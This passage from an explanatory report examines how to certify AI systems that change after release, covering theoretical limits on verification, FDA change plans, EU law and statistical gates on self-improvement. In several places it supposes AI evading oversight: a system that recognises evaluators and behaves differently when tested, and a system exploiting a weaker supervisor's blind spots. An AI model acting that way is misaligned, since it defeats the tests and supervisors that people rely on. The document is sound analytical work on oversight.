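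If a fixed system fails on input 1,001, a test that keeps growing will eventually reach that input and expose the fault, but the changing system's faults always move to inputs the test has not yet reached.

However, the construction works only if the designer knows the test inputs in advance. Suppose people use the system on a million different inputs and it answers only 1,001 of them correctly. An assessor who picks one input at random after the version is complete has a 99.9% chance of exposing the system. A system that fails on only one input in a million would pass 30,000 random trials about 97% of the time. But if the requirement allows one failure in 10,000 uses, and the trials resemble real use, that system meets the requirement and the certificate is true.

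The theorem is also broader than its proof supports. Gumbau Mezquita states it for every non-trivial property that a program without outputs lacks. The proof works only if a wrong output on an untested input makes the system unsafe, and that isn't true for every such property. If safety means only that $f(0) = 0$, checking the output at 0 is enough to determine whether the system is safe.

An assessor who can read the code also has more evidence than a list of outputs. A finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs, as it does for a program whose only instruction is to output 0. This weakens Gumbau Mezquita's argument that any check that finishes must inspect only a bounded part of a system's behaviour. Theorem 9 is most relevant to systems that people can analyse only by running them, which is mostly the case for large neural networks today. A learning system might even come to resemble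 the construction without anyone designing it to, as the Oxford initiative's coding assistant would if it learned to recognise evaluators.

### Who checks the checker

The idea that AI can't be verified is older than these theorems. Yampolskiy (2016) argued for it informally in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, starting from mathematical proofs. A proof is only as trustworthy as the person or program that checked it, but that checker could be mistaken and needs checking too, and so on without end. More checking raises the probability that the proof is right, but never to 100%. In practice, the chain usually stops at a human, whose reasoning nobody knows how to verify.

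Yampolskiy extends this to software and then to AI. He argues that the more generally intelligent and capable a system is, the less likely anyone is to be able to predict, control or verify it, and that AI is therefore "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe". He supports the claim about capability mainly with quotations from other researchers, not a proof. He repeated the passage in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), along with an older complaint that designers don't know how to calculate the reliability of software.

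The endless chain of checkers is a problem for every proof and program, including the software in a lift, whether or not the system changes. It is therefore no reason to certify fixed systems but refuse changing ones. It is also a weak objection to safety certificates in general, because a certificate that allows one failure in 10,000 uses is not a claim of 100% certainty. Yampolskiy accepts that probabilistic methods should be able to give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

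Gumbau Mezquita's Theorem 8 is a formal version of the same regress. It describes a tower of AI systems in which each supervises the one below it. Every supervisor can compute anything a computer can, and modifies itself. By Theorem 7, no algorithm can decide in general whether such a supervisor will remain reliable after its next update. The same is true of any supervisor added on top, so no finite tower gives a guarantee.

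The paper argues that a supervisor has to be as powerful as the system it supervises, because a weaker one would have blind spots that the system could exploit. But it doesn't explain why the supervisor has to modify itself. A supervisor that never changed would fall outside Theorem 7, however powerful it was. A checker also probably doesn't always have to be as powerful as the system it checks, since a short program can verify a long proof that it could never have found.

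### Giving up a perfect method

Rice's theorem and the example of the delayed emergency stop rule out any single method that judges every possible update correctly. An assessor can still use a less ambitious method, such as a sound check, which never approves an unsafe system but rejects some safe ones. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a similar limit for automated rules that accept or reject updates. They note that their theorems concern the worst case and don't imply that systems can't improve themselves or that nobody can build a useful check for a restricted setting.

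Pérez-Acle studies what a sound check can determine about whether a program will ever perform a forbidden action. Anyone who runs an unsafe program for long enough will see it perform the action, but no amount of watching is enough to clear every safe program. However, a gatekeeper needs only a checkable set that includes all the programs it must admit and none of the forbidden ones, so it doesn't have to classify every program.

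The simplest such rule admits only programs whose code doesn't contain the forbidden instruction. The eBPF verifier, which is in everyday use, applies a more sophisticated rule. It checks small programs before they run inside the kernel, the core of an operating system, and admits only those it can prove safe. It rejects the rest, including some that are harmless.

Every sound check of this kind fails to approve infinitely many safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write one. The program searches for a valid approval of itself under the check's own rules, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound check can't approve this program, because the approval would make it unsafe. The search therefore never succeeds and the program never performs the action, so the check has failed to approve a safe program. For four sample checks of 64 to 409 characters, the program was only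 about 940 characters longer than the check.

Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small artificial language. Sound methods settled whether a program was safe in 98.2% of cases and were never wrong. In a second experiment with 2.2 million longer random programs, watching for only eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs at the greatest length, 24 instructions, while watching for 128 steps missed none.

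These results are mildly encouraging, but they come from tiny random programs. Pérez-Acle doesn't offer them as an estimate of how AI agents behave, and a system that has learned to pass a check is very different from a random program. A crude check also rejects a quickly growing share of safe models as the models get larger. In a further experiment on complete finite models, the rule that bans the forbidden action outright admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A check that rejects every update is sound, so the hard part for a system the size of a language model is finding a sound check that accepts enough useful updates.

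The other option is to restrict the updates. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that Theorem 7 may no longer apply if a system may choose only from a small, fixed set of permitted changes, though the system would lose some of its capacity for self-improvement. The retina software, for example, could be allowed to rewrite the layout of its reports but not the part that classifies photographs. An assessor could verify this restriction once and rely on it for as long as it stays in force. But it would stop the software from learning to miss fewer diseased eyes, which is the improvement patients need most.

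## Approving a plan of changes in advance

A change plan can cover harmless updates, such as a new report layout, as well as retraining and other larger improvements, provided that the regulator approved those improvements along with the first version and each one passes its test. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the maker can build the new version and test it before release instead of having to predict what the update will do.

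Under such a plan, the regulator examines only the first version before signing the certificate, but the certificate also covers every later version that the maker can reach through listed changes that pass their tests. If a plan lists five changes and the maker can make any combination of them, there are $2^5 = 32$ possible versions. Ten changes give 1,024. A change such as "retrain on new photographs" can lead to any number of versions, depending on the photographs.

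The attraction of a plan is speed, because without one a US maker generally needs a new authorisation for each significant change. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* that in 2024 the FDA took a median of 151 days to clear AI devices through its most common route, which compares a device with one already on the market. In the earlier retina software example, each month without the repair results in 250 missed eyes, so a review of that length would result in about 1,250. A plan removes the wait for the review, but the test still takes time.

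### The three parts of an FDA plan

Congress gave change plans a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends a plan in three parts. The first final version, from December 2024, had the same title and structure. The guidance is not binding, so a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

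The first part is the description of modifications, which lists the planned changes. The FDA advises makers to propose only a limited number, each specific enough to test. Suitable changes include retraining to improve measured performance, accepting new sources of input such as another make of scanner, and sometimes making a version for a subgroup of the original patients. The description also states how often updates will happen, whether a person takes part in them and whether every customer gets the same version. A maker may propose different versions for different hospitals, or even for individual patients, if it explains which local conditions justify them.

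The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, and fixes the pass marks in advance. Test data have to be separate from training data and should generally come from other sites. The maker compares each new version with both the original and the previous version, which guards against small losses adding up over many updates. The maker also checks aspects of performance that the change was not supposed to affect.

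If a change fails its test, the maker records the failure and leaves the change out. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, points out that this applies only to an "unresolvable" failure. The maker may repeat the test if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, such as, presumably, a computer fault during the test. This exception is reasonable, but it lets the maker judge the cause, and each repetition gives a bad version another chance to pass.

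The third part, the impact assessment, compares the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against groups of patients. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Five changes can produce 32 possible versions, since each may or may not be made, which is a good practical reason to keep the list short.

A plan for the retina software might list one change, retraining on photographs from the older camera to reduce misses on that camera from 30% to at most 10%. The protocol could require a test on photographs from clinics that supplied no training data, in which misses on the newer camera must stay below 7%. The impact assessment would weigh the expected benefit against the risk that the retrained software raises more false alarms and sends healthy people to specialists.

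### What still needs a new application

A planned change has to keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also considers most changes to the conditions and patients a device is for too hard to assess in advance, although it leaves room for a few, such as use with an additional component. Its hypothetical examples give a fair idea of where the limit lies:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
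|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | A claim to predict a patient's instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the listed minimum | A thermal camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Feeding-tube X-ray software | Higher sensitivity and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung |
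| Ventilator software | Retraining for a listed group of patients by the listed method | The same retraining with a different reference standard |

The ventilator example shows that a planned change must also be made by the planned method. The maker retrains for the patients it listed, but it can't establish the right answers in the way the protocol describes and has to use another method, so the plan no longer applies.

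In the patient monitor example, the maker retrains the model to improve its sensitivity, but the sensitivity stays the same. However, the maker notices that the new model can predict instability before it starts, which the old one could not. The plan has no test for this ability, so the maker can't advertise it without a new application. Even a narrow system can gain an ability that nobody planned, and the maker knows about this one only because somebody noticed it.

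A device changed in breach of its plan would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application.

### Whether a device may learn by itself

The guidance allows automatic updates in principle. It covers changes that software installs without any human step, which it calls continuous learning, and mentions devices that adapt continuously to new data during use. In the FDA's January webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), one official confirmed that the guidance applies to continuously learning devices, and another said it also applies to generative AI but contains no specific advice on it. The August 2025 version still covers both automatic and manual updates, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

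An automatic update still has to pass a test, because the plan links every change to a pass mark. The retina software could retrain itself overnight, test the new version on a reserved set of photographs and install it in the morning if it passed, without human involvement. It is much harder to see how a plan could cover a model whose weights shift after every patient, since there would be no time to run the test between versions. The FDA suggests that makers define "boundaries or guardrails" for automatic updates but leaves the details to discussions with each maker.

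Other parts of the guidance also seem to assume that devices change in separate releases. The labelling should describe the version in use, and a new version of a device that carries a unique identifier needs a new identifier. A manufacturer would struggle to meet either requirement for a device that changed every hour.

### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), lung scarring with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish IPF from more than 200 other lung diseases, sometimes with a surgical biopsy that carries a real risk of death. The first version of Fibresolve analysed only computed tomography (CT) scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update under that plan.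 Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

In the update, the maker went beyond routine retraining and added a second neural network with a different design, a vision transformer, which also takes in the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). The new version combines the results of both networks. If any of the three extra values is missing, it uses only the original network.

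The plan required the new version to meet the endpoints of the original trial. Sensitivity, the share of IPF patients the software identifies, had to be above 30%. Specificity, the share of other patients it clears, had to be above 80%. The maker also had to show that neither figure was 10 or more percentage points lower than in the first version. The maker ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original trial, of whom 83 had IPF.

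| | First version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| IPF patients identified, all scans | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other patients cleared, all scans | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |
| IPF patients identified, thin-slice scans | 22 of 40 (55.0%) | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |
| Other patients cleared, thin-slice scans | 80 of 97 (82.5%) | 82 of 97 (84.5%) |

Doctors are meant to use the software on thin-slice scans. On all scans together, the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, and for specificity from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 3.7. The largest loss in either interval was far smaller than 10 points, so the update passed.

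It is less certain that the new version is an improvement. The two versions agreed on about 290 of the 300 patients. The totals imply that the new version was correct for about eight of the other ten and the old version for about two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. But the tests were meant to show that the update had not made the software appreciably worse, and for these patients they did.

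The pass marks were modest. To show at the usual 5% significance level that sensitivity is above 30%, the software must identify at least 33 of the 83 IPF patients, so the new version could have found one patient fewer than the old one and still passed. In patients whose lung capacity was still above 75% of the expected value, both versions found only 11.8% of IPF cases. Software that misses more than half of IPF patients can be useful if doctors treat a positive result as a reason to avoid a biopsy and disregard a negative one. Still, the plan carried over whatever standard the FDA had accepted for the first version.

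Reusing the same patients costs far less than a new trial and makes the comparison more precise, because differences between two groups of patients can't distort it. The maker also reports that none of these patients were in the training data. But registries and trials collected the cases between 2005 and 2018, so the test provides little evidence of how the update performs on today's patients and scanners. For this reason, the FDA wants plans to explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data. If the maker kept using the same 300 patients for later updates, it could also end up favouring changes that happen to work well on those patients.

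### How many makers use plans

Almarie and colleagues found change plans in the public summaries of 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The rate was lower for radiology devices (15 of 125) than for devices in all other specialties combined (13 of 43). The rate was 24% for US makers and 11% for foreign ones.

These figures probably understate the interest in plans. The final guidance appeared on 4 December 2024, and given typical review times, the makers of almost all these devices must have applied before then, when they had only a draft to follow. However, that draft had been available since April 2023, and a plan is optional. If the FDA and the maker can't agree on a plan, the FDA may authorise the device without one, so some makers may have dropped their plans to avoid delay. All 168 devices were in the FDA's middle risk class, so the study can't show whether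 plans are workable for the most dangerous products.

### The European exception for planned changes

The EU's AI Act includes a similar idea, in far less detail. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), an unplanned change counts as substantial only if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose.

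Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them during the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also describe the technical means that will keep the system compliant. European law therefore expressly allows a system to keep learning under its original certificate, as long as it changes only in the ways the provider described.

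The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July 2026 and set fixed new dates for the high-risk rules, replacing a proposed delay that would have depended on whether the Commission thought everything was ready. Those rules do not yet apply to AI in medical devices, so the exception has not been tested there in practice. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) takes the amendments into account and still describes both the duty to reassess and the exception in these terms.

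They also point out that the Act does not specify how much detail a provider must give about planned changes. Until standards settle this, they would treat retraining as a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the documentation. This cautious reading could mean that the exception rarely applies, since retraining is usually meant to alter performance. Providers could avoid this problem by recording a range. If the documentation for the retina software gave a miss rate of between 3% and 10% of diseased eyes, retraining that reduced misses from 7% to 5% would stay within what the assessor had approved.

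A single overall range would not be enough, because the software could stay at 7% overall while getting better for one group of patients and worse for another. The provider would need ranges for each group that matters, and the more ranges it records, the more its documentation would resemble an FDA protocol.

### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, lists products that an independent body must assess before sale. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. A camera system that learns to recognise hands and stops a press when one comes too close could be such a component. The regulation is more permissive than the draft rules for medicine factories because it does not ban these components.

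The 2023 text does not define "self-evolving", and it is unclear whether the term covers a model that its maker trained with machine learning and then froze. The ordinary meaning suggests that it doesn't, because a frozen model's behaviour no longer evolves. The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards that could arise after sale from the intended evolution of such behaviour, which only makes sense for a system that keeps changing. However, the regulation justifies the stricter procedure partly by these systems' opacity and dependence on data, which frozen neural networks share. Excluding frozen models seems the more natural reading, but a maker that relied on it would be taking a legal risk.

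Under the narrower reading, freezing the hand-recognition model before sale would remove it from this category, even though it might still fail to recognise a gloved hand. The law would then use change as a stand-in for danger, although the first test of a frozen component can be as hard to get right as the re-test of one that keeps learning.

According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the 2026 amendments moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex to avoid overlaps between the two laws. For products in Section B, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems generally take effect only through the law of the sector. Machine makers will therefore have to look to machinery law, not directly to Article 43(4), for the treatment of planned changes. The Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes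 that the manufacturer foresaw or planned.

### How much a plan has to specify

A very detailed plan is easy to enforce but soon becomes too narrow. If the retina plan permits retraining only on photographs from two named cameras, the maker has to apply again when clinics buy a third. A plan that permits "any retraining that improves accuracy" would last for years, but the regulator would be relying almost entirely on the maker's good intentions. The FDA decides case by case, and may accept a change for one device that it would reject for another.

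The guidance sensibly suggests that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. This helps explain how Fibresolve's maker could add a whole new neural network. The software gives one yes-or-no answer about one disease, so testing those answers covers nearly everything it does, however it works internally. For a product like this, the regulator can be fairly relaxed about how the model changes if the test is strict.

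The maker tests each new version itself, and the FDA does not intend to review again whether changes made under a plan were adequate, even when the maker later applies for something else. An independent assessor has therefore approved the procedure, but only the maker has stated that the new version passed. In certification terms, each later version has something closer to a provider's declaration than a third-party certificate. That declaration still has considerable value, because the maker must keep records under its quality system and faces penalties for breaking the plan. An assessor who wanted more assurance could keep a secret set of test cases and run each new version on them, though this would take up some of the time the plan was meant to save.

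### Plans for general systems

General systems fit badly into this approach because no test covers everything they do. Suppose the maker of a general assistant plans to retrain it to write better computer code. The maker can test the assistant's code, but the retraining might also change how it answers questions about drug doses or how readily it refuses dangerous requests. A protocol that follows the FDA's model would require checks on every aspect of performance that the change was not supposed to affect. With five planned changes and 1,000 known uses, that means 5,000 checks, and people will still find other uses.

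The limit on intended use doesn't help much either. The patient monitor is meant to detect instability, so predicting it clearly goes beyond the intended use. But for a system built for open-ended tasks, almost any new ability could count as within its intended use.

The maker of a medical product can avoid part of this problem by using a general model for one stated purpose, such as deciding how urgently patients need to see a doctor. The plan then needs tests only for that purpose, and the certificate covers the product, not the general model inside it. But the model's supplier can still cause problems by updating it. Khan and Saeed work through a case in which such an update changes the order in which a triage system ranks patients, although the company that sells the system has done nothing. They would treat this as a substantial modification and return to the last validated version until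 a new assessment is complete. That works only if the supplier still offers the old version, so the seller would need a contract that guarantees access to it.

A plan could also specify only the tests and leave the changes open. Any change that passed could go into service, so the maker would no longer have to foresee which ones its engineers, or the system itself, might make. The certificate's reliability would then depend almost entirely on how often bad changes passed the tests.

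## Certifying the rule that accepts or rejects each change

When a plan fixes the tests but doesn't specify the changes, an assessor could certify the tests instead of each version of the system. The assessor would examine the acceptance rule once, including its test data, pass marks and protection against tampering, and state how often it accepts changes it should reject. Such a certificate gives less information about any one version than a direct assessment would, but it doesn't lapse with the next update, because the rule stays fixed while the system changes.

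Researchers look at the rate of false acceptances, which are installed changes that fail the requirement the gate was meant to enforce. They also ask how many useful changes get through and how much testing each one needs.

### Installing a change only on proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the computer, the time and other resources that computation uses, whatever the program's makers know about the environment, the starting program itself, and a utility function such as expected future reward. The searcher systematically generates possible rewrites and tries to prove them useful. It installs a rewrite once it has proved that switching now gives higher utility than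 leaving the program alone and searching further. The utility of searching further takes into account any better rewrites that might be found later, so the machine won't take a small gain now if waiting has a higher expected value.

The rewrite may even replace the proof searcher. This does not bypass the gate, because the proof has to cover everything that follows from the switch, including the rewrites the new searcher would make.

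Like any sound check, the machine misses some good changes because it makes only those it can prove are improvements. Schmidhuber points out that Rice's theorem concerns infinite domains, which matter little to a machine that encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. Some proofs may even be easy, such as showing that a rewrite that doubles a subroutine's speed will save more time than it takes to install.

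An assessor would have to certify the axioms, the utility function and the starting code. The axioms about the environment would be the hardest to certify. A proof that retraining will help the retina software would need axioms about what diseased eyes look like in photographs, and nobody can write those down. The proof is also about utility, so it covers safety only to the extent that the utility function does.

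### How a series of small losses adds up

Most makers can offer test results but no proof. They often aim to show that a new version is "non-inferior", meaning that it isn't worse than the old one by more than a set margin. They need a margin because no finite trial can show that the two versions are exactly as good as each other.

The trouble starts when the maker compares each version only with the one before. Suppose the retina software finds 95% of diseased eyes and the gate tolerates a loss of 1 percentage point per update. Over 20 updates, the permitted loss is

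$$20 \times 1 \text{ point} = 20 \text{ points},$$

so the software could end up finding only 75% of diseased eyes, although every approval followed the rule. This is the worst case. A test at the usual 5% level would pass a version that is a full point worse only about one time in twenty. But with enough test data, versions that are half a point worse would pass almost every time, and 20 of those cost 10 points.

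Statisticians call this gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software. To be approved, a new model had to be non-inferior on both sensitivity and specificity, with a margin of 5 points on each, and better on at least one. In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures alternated, so both fell by 1.25 points after every two changes. The rule that compared each model only with the last approved one allowed this decline, and the final model was much worse than the first on both measures.

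Comparing each new version with the original instead limits how far performance can fall below its starting level, but it lets the software lose whatever it has gained since. Feng and colleagues also simulated models that improved for a while and then alternately declined and improved. A rule that compared new versions only with the original did about as badly as approving everything. The FDA's comparison with both the original and the previous version is better, but it would still allow software to climb from 80% to 95% and then slide back to 79%, one point at a time.

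Feng and colleagues closed this gap by requiring each new model to be acceptable compared with every model approved before it. They also gave the gate an error budget, which limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. Each test uses part of the budget, and that part is restored once the test drops out of the window. If the window never ends, none of the budget is restored, and the gate eventually can hardly approve anything. These stricter gates prevented the decline in the first simulation. In the second, however, the gate that compared each new model only with the last approved one had the best average performance, because it approved improvements more readily.

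The method needs fresh data from a fairly stable population. If changes in the patients keep changing how the models rank, Feng and colleagues consider it hard even to define a bad approval.

### A limit on ever accepting a useless change

A gate can avoid bio-creep by tolerating no loss. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a gate that accepts a candidate only if there is statistical evidence that it beats the current version on a chosen score. The remaining danger is random error. If a gate tests 20 useless candidates, each at the 5% level, the chance that it accepts at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

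The solution is to make each test stricter than the last. Let $\alpha_k$ be the permitted error level of test number $k$, which is the highest allowed probability of accepting a candidate that is no improvement. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Therefore

$$P(\text{the gate ever accepts a non-improving change}) \le \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \dots$$

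The maker has to choose levels whose sum never exceeds a total budget $\delta$. One choice is $\alpha_k = \delta/[k(k+1)]$, because

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \left(1 - \tfrac12\right) + \left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac13\right) + \left(\tfrac13 - \tfrac14\right) + \dots = 1.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't improve the score is at most 5%, however long the system runs, so there is at least a 95% chance that the score never falls.

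The result holds even if the system uses everything it learned from earlier tests to design its next candidate. But the maker has to freeze the candidate and fix the error level before drawing the test cases, and the cases have to be a fair sample of the chosen task. Failed tests also count, so a maker who tries ten candidates and reports only the one that passed has used ten tests.

### What the guarantee costs

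Suppose a candidate is truly better by $\mu = 0.02$, or 2 percentage points, and the maker wants a 90% chance that the gate accepts it. The permitted chance of missing it is then $\beta = 0.1$. For one simple test, which uses only the fact that scores lie between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues show that it is enough to have

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

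cases, each of which both versions have to handle. At the first test, $\alpha_1 = 0.05/2 = 0.025$, and the formula gives $5{,}000 \times (1.92 + 1.52)^2$, or about 59,000 cases. At the tenth, $\alpha_{10} = 0.05/110 \approx 0.00045$, and the number rises to about 92,000. Ten such tests in a row need about 805,000 cases.

These numbers are sufficient but often far larger than necessary. Two versions of the same software usually agree on most cases, so a test that looks only at the disagreements can need fewer cases in total. The last column of the table assumes that the versions disagree on 10% of cases and uses a standard approximation.

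| Test number | Permitted error level | Cases by the formula | Cases if versions disagree on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 59,000 | 2,600 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 92,000 | 5,300 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 126,000 | 8,100 |

The number of cases needed grows slowly with the number of tests but quickly as the gains get smaller. Detecting a gain of 1 point takes four times as many cases as detecting a gain of 2. This is a problem for a mature product, whose remaining improvements are mostly small.

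Wu and colleagues tried the gate on an image classifier. In a sample of 25,000 images, the first candidate correctly classified 3,941 that the current version got wrong and misclassified 954 that the current version got right, so the gate accepted it. They trained the second candidate from this accepted version. It corrected 401 of the accepted version's errors but introduced 405 new ones, so the gate rejected it. Each test took about half a minute of computing because the images already had correct labels. For a medical device, specialists would have to supply those labels.

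Their simulations raise some doubt about whether the lifetime guarantee is worth the improvements lost to it. In one set, over 40 rounds, the gate accepted a non-improving change in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3% to 4% for a gate that tested every candidate at the 5% level. Nearly all of the difference came from changes that had no effect. Both gates accepted harmful changes extremely rarely, and the stricter gate ended with lower scores because it rejected more real improvements. In another experiment, with settings for a numerical program, neither gate made an error, while a gate that relied on eight quick comparisons accepted a harmful change in 76.5% of runs. These experiments make a strong case for using some proper test and a weaker one for shrinking the error levels, although only the shrinking levels give a guarantee for an unlimited number of updates.

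If the amount of evidence per test is capped while the levels keep shrinking, the gate eventually stops accepting any changes, so the system behind it stays fixed. Wu and colleagues prove this under certain conditions, including a limit on how strongly the evidence from a single test can favour a candidate.

### Limiting the share of bad changes

A gate can accept more updates if its guarantee is about the proportion of accepted updates that are bad. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, November 2026) presents such a gate, called TRUST, which controls changes to a language-model agent's harness while the model inside stays frozen.

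TRUST counts an update as bad if it lowers the average score by at least a set tolerance, which was 10 points in the main experiments. Each test starts with an evidence score of 1, which rises when the update does better than the tolerated loss and falls when it does worse. TRUST accepts the update if the evidence score reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the error level for that round. A bad update has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of being accepted.

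The error level depends on how many updates TRUST has already accepted. With 30 rounds, a total budget of 30% and equal spending, the level in each round is

$$\alpha = 0.01 \times (\text{updates accepted so far} + 1).$$

The first acceptance therefore needs an evidence score of 100, while the fifth needs only 20. The lower threshold stays within the budget because a bad update makes up a smaller share of a longer list. If TRUST has already accepted four updates, a bad fifth one makes up at most a fifth of the accepted updates. Its chance of being accepted is at most 5%, so it adds at most 1% to the expected share of bad updates. Thirty rounds add at most 30%. A language model also reads the history and moves more of the budget to promising candidates, but the guarantee doesn't depend on how well it chooses them.

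Gao and colleagues tested TRUST with two language models on three benchmarks. HotpotQA asks for answers that combine facts from several documents, DROP requires counting and arithmetic on a text, and APPS is a set of programming problems. Each run had 30 rounds and used 200 questions to check candidates, with another 300 held back to measure the true effect. The table gives averages over the six combinations of model and benchmark.

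| Gate | Gain in score (points) | Share of accepted updates that were no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 | 45.59% |
| Separate statistical test for each update (PACE) | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, two versions | 0 and 2.8 | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% |

The drop from 45.59% to 2.78% is large, and this measure was stricter than TRUST's own because it counted every update that failed to improve the score. The largest fall in score during a run also shrank, from an average of 5.0 points to 0.05. But the 2.78% comes from few cases, since the published averages and standard errors imply that only two of the 30 runs contained an update that failed to improve the score. PACE did slightly better on this measure, and the gain in final score over the gate that accepts any higher score was only about 1 point.

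The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three updates in all these runs, which is unsurprising with so few questions. For a test with 200 cases, the formula above requires a true gain of about 34 points at the first attempt. TRUST's test was also easier to pass, since it only had to rule out a 10-point loss.

The guarantee is much weaker than these results. It allows an average of three in ten accepted updates to lower the score by 10 points or more. It also ignores smaller losses and measures each loss from the current version, so bio-creep is possible again. Ten accepted updates that each lower the score by 9 points would take it from 90 to zero, and none of them would be bad by TRUST's definition.

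Under a guarantee about proportions, a system that proposes many trivial changes can also lengthen the list of accepted updates and so lower the evidence needed for the next one. Feng and colleagues designed their own gate for proportions to prevent this. They let the allowance grow only with models that had proved superior to an earlier standard, because a maker could otherwise gain more approvals by switching back and forth between two equally good models.

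TRUST reuses the same 200 questions in every round, so candidates can become fitted to those questions. It corrects for this by requiring more evidence from questions it has used before. The guarantee holds only if the correction is large enough, and Gao and colleagues have no method for working out from the data how large it must be.

### Gates that classify and gates that prove

All statistical gates make some errors. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) argues that this makes them unsuitable for very long series of changes, and that safety requires gates that prove each change safe.

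The argument starts with gates that classify. Such a gate measures some features of a proposed change and predicts from them whether it is safe. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features, a stricter threshold blocks more of both. For features with a normal distribution, the best possible gate accepts a share of the safe changes equal to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon) + \Delta\right),$$

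where $\varepsilon$ is the share of unsafe changes it accepts, $\Delta$ is the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If the false acceptance rates over a million steps may add up to 1, then $\varepsilon$ is one in a million at each step. With $\Delta = 1$, the gate accepts about 87 in every million safe changes. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 for a gate that proves changes safe and accepts half of them.

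The proving gate in this comparison accepts new weights if they are close enough to weights already verified. Suppose an assessor has verified that a controller keeps a robot at least $m$ from every obstacle in a list of scenarios. Suppose also that moving the controller's weights by a distance $d$ shifts the robot's path by at most $L \times d$. Any new weights within $m/L$ of the verified ones are then safe in those scenarios, so the gate only has to measure how far the weights have moved.

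The two numbers aren't really comparable, because the proving gate reached 500,000 with much smaller changes. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), a companion paper, reports experiments in which the changes for the proving gate were about 30 times smaller than those for the classifiers. At the classifiers' step size, the proving gate would have accepted fewer than one change in a million. All the accepted versions also stay within the same small region around the original, so half a million acceptances may amount to very little improvement. Going further requires verifying a new version in full and drawing a new region around it. Scrivens did this ten times for a simulated robot, and the robot's performance improved by about 10%, compared with 3% inside a single region.

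The figure of 87 depends just as heavily on $\Delta$. In three simulated robots, Scrivens measured separations below 0.1, which would reduce the 87 to less than 2. But if the overlap comes from noisy test results, a gate can increase the separation by testing more. Averaging 25 independent measurements multiplies it by five, and with $\Delta = 5$ the same formula gives about 597,000 accepted changes, more than for the proving gate. The ceiling would still fall behind over a long enough series if the amount of testing stayed the same. The Statistical Gödel Machine avoids this by using more cases as its tests get stricter, with the drawback described above.

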